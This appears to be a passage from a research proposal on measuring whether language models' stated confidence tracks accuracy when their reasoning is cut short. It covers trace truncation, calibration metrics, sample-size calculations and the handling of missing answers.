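Asking the model to be brief isn't enough to set a budget. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. A provider's limits may also have little effect if the model rarely reaches them. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Claude averaged 437, 575 and 620 reasoning tokens with ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192, so raising the ceiling eightfold made the reasoning only 1.4 times as long. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) reports more direct control when software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning at a set length.

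The procedure for each question and document version is:

1. The model reasons once without a limit, and the software stores the trace.
2. The software cuts a copy of the trace at each budget and inserts the closing marker.
3. It adds "Answer:" and allows the model a few dozen tokens, which leaves little room for more reasoning inside the answer.
4. A fixed prompt asks how likely that answer is to be correct, from 0% to 100%.

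Cutting off a stored reasoning trace is equivalent to stopping the model live if the model doesn't know about the limit, because it writes the same way up to the cut as it would with no limit. Using a stored trace also makes comparisons between limits less noisy, because every limit is applied to the same trace.

Researchers should count every token the model generates, including the answer, the confidence report and any failed attempts, and publish the share of traces that each budget shortened. For agents, which call a model repeatedly to complete a task, they should also count calls and input tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings in eight models. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Turning reasoning off made those tasks 4.6 times as expensive.

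With most commercial models, researchers can choose only an effort setting or a token limit, so they should compare results across those settings and report how many tokens were used. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* instead relates its results to the number of tokens each model actually used. This avoids treating the setting or limit as a measure of how much the model reasoned, but models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so an apparent effect of reasoning length may partly be an effect of difficulty.

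### Judging the same answer at every budget

A smaller reasoning budget can change both the model's answer and its assessment of that answer. To separate these effects, the researchers also give the model a proposed answer along with the question and the complete document. The model reasons about the proposed answer up to each budget, then states how likely the answer is to be correct. Because the proposed answers are the same at every budget, accuracy and the uncertainty term of the Brier score can't change. Any change in the gap, the Brier score or AUROC must therefore come from the assessment. In the main experiment, AUROC could rise just because the smaller budget added errors that were easy to recognise.

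This condition ensures that the model rates the same answer at every budget. It doesn't fully separate judging from solving, because the model may still check a proposed calculation by redoing it.

Each question needs one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, which the model judges in separate conversations. The model's stated confidence can depend heavily on whether the answer appears in its own turn or the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested identical answers in both positions. Across six open models, stated confidence was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn. The difference ranged from 1.5 to 35 points depending on the model.

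Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the answer to the user's turn because this improved calibration. But they asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, three of which were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. A safer recommendation for experiments on reasoning budgets is to attribute the answer in the same way every time.

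The wording of an answer affects a model's stated confidence in it, even when no source is named. Kim and Kang gave five open models answers without saying who wrote them. On trivia questions, the models stated 11 points more confidence in the standard form of a right answer than in another accepted form. Across all their datasets, a right answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer written by another model, and in 22% of pairs it received less. The exact text of each proposed answer therefore has to stay the same at every budget.

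These models gave their ratings without reasoning, so the weak separation suggests what to expect at a reasoning budget of zero. Researchers can also include absurd answers to check that the model's rating depends on the answer at all. Kim and Kang's models stated an average confidence of 18% for answers taken from unrelated questions.

### Telling the model about its limit

A model told that it has few tokens to reason with might reason differently, report lower confidence, or both. *Budget Internalization* includes a related comparison that measured accuracy and reasoning length but not confidence. A sentence at the start of the trace gave the model a limit of 16,000 tokens, while the software allowed 64,000. The original model averaged about 23,400 tokens with or without the sentence, and its accuracy hardly changed (77.2% with it, 76.1% without). For a version trained with the sentence,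 including it shortened the reasoning from 10,600 tokens to 9,300, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.4%.

The proposed experiment enforces the same limit whether or not the model is told about it, and it tests two ways of telling the model. In one condition, the model is told its limit before it starts. This may change its trace, so a difference in confidence could come from the message or from the new trace. In the other condition, the software cuts the stored trace as before and mentions the cut only in the request for a confidence figure. The trace and answer are then the same as when the model isn't told, so only the confidence report can change.

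The second message, that the software cut the trace, also needs to be sent when the trace had in fact finished. If confidence falls as much after the false message as after the true one, the message has only made the model more cautious. This would narrow the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, but wouldn't help anyone tell which answers the cut had made worse.

### What to measure

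The researchers should report the overconfidence gap, the Brier score and AUROC at each budget and for each version of the document, separately for the two kinds of question. Pooling the two kinds would reward a model for stating lower confidence on all the calculations, even if it couldn't tell right calculations from wrong ones.

To measure how closely confidence follows accuracy, they divide the fall in mean confidence by the fall in accuracy:

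$$R = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{full}} - \bar{c}_{\text{low}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{acc}_{\text{low}}}$$

If $R$ is 1, confidence falls as much as accuracy. If $R$ is 0, confidence doesn't change, and if $R$ is negative, the model becomes more confident as it gets more answers wrong. The overconfidence gap grows by $1 - R$ times the fall in accuracy. With an $R$ of 0.5, for instance, a 20-point fall in accuracy adds 10 points to the gap.

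Mei and colleagues' results for different effort settings on graduate-level science questions imply an $R$ of about 0.5. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, the results for Llama-3.1-8B with heavy reasoning and with none imply an $R$ of about 0.1. $R$ is unstable when accuracy barely changes, because its denominator is close to zero. It is best used when accuracy falls by at least 10 points, and the change in the gap is the better measure in all other cases.

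The final outcome is the error rate when a confidence threshold set at one reasoning budget is applied at another. The researchers find the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, using a random half of the documents and no reasoning limit. They then apply it to the other half at every budget and record the coverage and the error rate among accepted answers. A developer would choose the permitted error rate based on how harmful a mistake would be, as in the answering rule for selective prediction.

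A correction fitted with one prompt may work less well with another, though the evidence for this comes from token probabilities rather than confidence reports. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that converted token probabilities into estimates of accuracy, then applied it to the same answers after a different prompt. On average, the Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted to that prompt, depending on the method and on which prompt the correction came from. They advise setting a threshold in the context where the software will use it.

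### Results for and against reliability

The researchers should choose the main comparison in advance, or they may end up reporting whichever budget looks worst. Here it is 256 tokens against no limit, with the complete document:

| Outcome | Counts for reliability | Counts against reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | The 90% interval for the change lies within ±5 points | The gap grows by at least 5 points, and the 95% interval excludes zero |
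| Ratio $R$, if accuracy falls by 10 points or more | 0.8 to 1.2 | Below 0.5 |
| AUROC for the model's own answers | Falls by less than 0.05 | Falls by at least 0.05, and the 95% interval excludes zero |
| AUROC for the supplied answers | Falls by less than 0.05 | Falls by at least 0.05, and the 95% interval excludes zero |
| Error rate among accepted answers, from 5% with no limit | Stays below 7% | Reaches 10% |

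Results that fall between the two columns are inconclusive. A change that isn't statistically significant isn't evidence of reliability, because a small experiment would often miss a real change. The first row therefore requires the whole interval to lie within limits set beforehand, which is called equivalence testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach to test whether a model's behaviour has changed.

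The Brier score isn't in the table because it also reflects the change in accuracy. It is more useful for the supplied answers, where accuracy is fixed.

The right remedy depends on the pattern of results. If the gap grows but AUROC doesn't fall, a separate correction for each budget could fix the reports. If the gap is stable but AUROC falls, the reports still give users a fair idea of the overall error rate but are less help in finding the wrong answers. If reports get worse for the model's own answers but not for the supplied ones, the problem would lie mainly in the kinds of mistake that short reasoning produces, and a second pass to check the answer might help even on a small budget.

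At every reasoning budget, when the document lacks the passage needed to answer the question, the model's confidence should drop to about its accuracy without that passage. If confidence instead rises with more reasoning while accuracy stays low, the extra reasoning is making the confidence report less reliable.

Most of these criteria concern changes between budgets. A model that was 30 points overconfident at every budget could pass the first one, so the researchers also need to publish the gap between confidence and accuracy at each budget.

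### How many questions the experiment needs

For question $j$, the change in the gap is

$$d_j = (c_{j,\text{low}} - z_{j,\text{low}}) - (c_{j,\text{full}} - z_{j,\text{full}})$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of $d_j$ over all questions is the change in the overconfidence gap. Comparing each question with itself removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others.

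Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions that such a paired comparison needs. If $s$ is the standard deviation of $d_j$ and $\delta$ is the smallest change worth detecting, then

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

The two $z$ values in this formula come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a change of 5 percentage points,

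$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5^2}{0.05^2} = 784$$

A standard deviation of 0.5 is plausible when about a quarter of the answers switch between right and wrong. Stated confidence usually varies much less than correctness, so those switches account for most of the variance. If 20% of answers change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the switches alone produce a standard deviation of 0.48. A pilot study would give a better estimate.

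Showing that the gap has *not* changed takes slightly more questions. If the true change is zero, the experiment needs about 857 questions to have an 80% chance of the 90% interval falling within ±5 points. Using 900 documents, with one question of each kind per document, is enough for both purposes. Detecting a 5-point difference between the changes on the two kinds of question could take nearly 1,600 questions of each kind.

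If the model answers 600 of 900 questions correctly, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.03. The experiment would reliably detect a fall of around 0.06, but a fall of 0.05 could easily be inconclusive. For the threshold test, if 540 answers pass and 5% of them are wrong, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

Many existing experiments are much smaller. Assuming the same standard deviation and one answer per question at each budget, the smallest change in the gap that an experiment could reliably detect is about 20 points with the 47 trap questions in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, about 8.5 points with the 270 questions that Podolak and Verma used, and about 26 points with the 30 problems of an AIME competition.

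Answering each question several times reduces only the noise that comes from the model's randomness. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Adding new questions usually helps more. Suppose 60% of the variance in $d_j$ comes from the model's randomness and 40% from real differences between questions. Four answers per question would reduce the number of questions from 784 to about 430, but the number of answers at each budget would rise from 784 to more than 1,700.

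Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, unless researchers want to study the lower temperature itself. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variance between questions.

Several questions about one document provide less information than the same number about different documents. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The proposal therefore has only one question of each kind per document, and any analysis that combines the two kinds should treat each document as a unit.

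The experiment would produce roughly 68,000 confidence reports per model but only about 18,000 traces, because the software can reuse each stored trace at several budgets. A smaller group could start with the complete document and the version without the needed passage, testing each with a 256-token budget and with no limit.

### Prompts and scoring rules

Changing how confidence is measured can shift results as much as the effects under study. When Kim and Kang changed only the text before a fixed answer, the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated confidence and token probability shifted by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its typical size (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed which of the two measures had the lower ECE. The wording of the instruction had a much larger effect than the position of the answer.

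Cutting a trace also changes the text before the answer, so token probabilities may change between budgets even if the answer is the same and just as well supported. Kim and Kang didn't test models that reason before they answer, so the size of this effect is unknown. Researchers who include token probabilities should calculate them after the text that produced each answer, and shouldn't assume that a given value means the same thing at two budgets.

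The rule for marking answers needs equal care. When Kim and Kang required an exact match instead of accepting answers that contained the reference or formed part of it, average accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7% on three of their datasets. A model whose reasoning is cut off might well write its answers in a less standard form, and a strict marking rule would then make accuracy seem to fall by more than the 5 points the experiment is designed to detect in the gap. The person or program marking the answers shouldn't have information about which budget produced them.

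The choice of ECE formula mattered far less, changing the comparison by at most 0.027 on average. The proposal avoids this dependence on the formula by using the overconfidence gap, which needs no bins.

### Missing answers

A model may fail to give an answer or a readable confidence figure, and this is likely to happen more often when its budget is small. In this invented example, the model fails to answer mostly the hard questions:

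| Condition | Answers | Right | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget | 100 | 70 | 80% | 10 points |
| Low budget, valid answers only | 60 | 48 | 85% | 5 points |
| Low budget, if the model had answered everything | 100 | 56 | 83% | 27 points |

The low budget appears to halve the gap, but in fact it would have nearly tripled.

Xi and colleagues checked for this kind of bias when training models to report an internal signal. Before training, 98% of Qwen3-14B's responses on TriviaQA included a readable confidence figure, but only 72% did on NQ-open, another set of factual questions. ECE on NQ-open was 0.436 for all responses with a figure, 0.423 for the questions on which every method they compared had given enough figures, and 0.410 when they counted each missing figure as zero confidence.

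The last method made a badly overconfident model look better, lowering its ECE on SimpleQA from 0.661 to 0.545. This is probably because many of the missing confidence figures belonged to wrong answers, for which the ideal confidence is zero. The main methods ranked the same under all three calculations. Missing data is more likely to distort a comparison between budgets, because the budget itself can determine which answers are missing, as the effort setting did in Hobor and colleagues' study.

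*Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) counts unfinished responses as wrong and warns that, under a fixed budget, this makes the effect of reasoning length hard to separate from whether the model finished. The proposed procedure reduces this problem by forcing an answer after every cut and reserving separate tokens for it. A pilot for *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that such a reserve was necessary to keep long reasoning from cutting off the visible answer.

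Some responses will be missing anyway. The main analysis should use questions with valid responses at both of the budgets being compared, and a second analysis should work out the best and worst cases. If a share $m$ of responses is missing, the true gap lies between

$$(1-m)\,\text{gap}_{\text{valid}} - m \quad \text{and} \quad (1-m)\,\text{gap}_{\text{valid}} + m$$

If 5% of the data is missing, the range is 10 points, too wide to show whether the gap changed by 5 points. The researchers should therefore aim for no more than 1% or 2% missing. They should also count explicit refusals separately from empty replies.

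### Questions lost at higher effort

More reasoning raises average accuracy on many tasks, but a model can still fail on questions it solved with less reasoning. Sun and colleagues gave the open model Inkling four attempts at each graduate-level science question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. At medium effort, the model solved 21 questions it had missed at low effort, but missed 5 it had solved. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5 more tasks at the effort level above high, but failed 8 it had solved at high effort.

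Such losses can occur by chance even if extra reasoning does no harm. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a question at either setting, a single run at each has a 25% chance of showing success at low effort and failure at high effort. With four attempts at each setting, the chance of an apparent loss is still about 6%. When Sun and colleagues checked their findings on another benchmark with four runs per task, losses still occurred, but at rates comparable to chance, so the researchers don't describe them as systematic.

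The proposed experiment includes a second run with no reasoning limit, using a new random seed. Comparing the two unlimited runs shows how often answers and confidence change even when the budget stays the same. If 10% of answers change from right to wrong between these runs, a similar rate at a lower budget is no evidence that reducing the budget made the answers worse.

The experiment also needs more questions when some answers change from wrong to right. Suppose accuracy falls by 15 points. If 15% of answers change from right to wrong and none change from wrong to right, detecting a 5-point change in the gap takes about 400 questions. If 20% change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right, it takes about 710.

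Researchers may want to know whether the model was less confident on the questions it stopped answering correctly when its reasoning was reduced. They should use separate runs to identify those questions and to measure confidence on them, because one unlucky answer can put a question in that group. With several runs per reasoning budget, they can use half to sort the questions and the other half to compare confidence.

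### Ratings of effort and prediction intervals

Asking a model to rate its effort may be more useful than asking how confident it is. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on effort, ability, confidence and four other qualities. The researchers reversed the effort scale, so that low effort meant a high chance of success. On average across the models, effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution. Confidence was almost always too optimistic, while effort was sometimes too pessimistic.

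Because a rating of 4 for effort isn't a probability, Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale and treated them as estimates of success. The calibration result depends partly on that conversion, but the AUROC results don't. The best single rating for each model beat confidence by about 7 to 10 points on average, although picking the best of several ratings afterwards makes the advantage look larger. Effort did best on tasks that required complex reasoning, while ability and confidence were more often the best predictors on tasks that mainly required recalling facts.

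Thinking about effort before answering also helped some models decide when to abstain. On the harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 35.2% of its attempted answers right when prompted to consider its confidence and 39.4% when prompted to consider effort. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with the effort prompt (27.0%) than with the confidence prompt (27.8%).

*Beyond Confidence* doesn't vary the reasoning budget in its main experiments, and a short budget could make effort ratings misleading. A model stopped after 100 tokens might report low effort because it had done little work, and since the reversed scale treats low effort as a sign of success, the rating would wrongly predict a correct answer. The prompt should therefore ask how much effort a reliable answer would require, not how much the model has used. Researchers can ask this on a separate copy of the same trace so that the effort rating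 and the confidence figure don't influence each other. They can then use half of the answers produced without a reasoning limit to convert the ratings into probabilities, and test that conversion at the smaller budgets.

When questions have numerical answers, a test can also ask for prediction intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals on forecasting questions. All three fell short of the requested coverage at every level, and by more at higher levels. A test on reduced reasoning should therefore use at least two levels, such as 80% and 95%. If a smaller reasoning budget makes the estimates less accurate, the intervals should widen enough to keep the same coverage.
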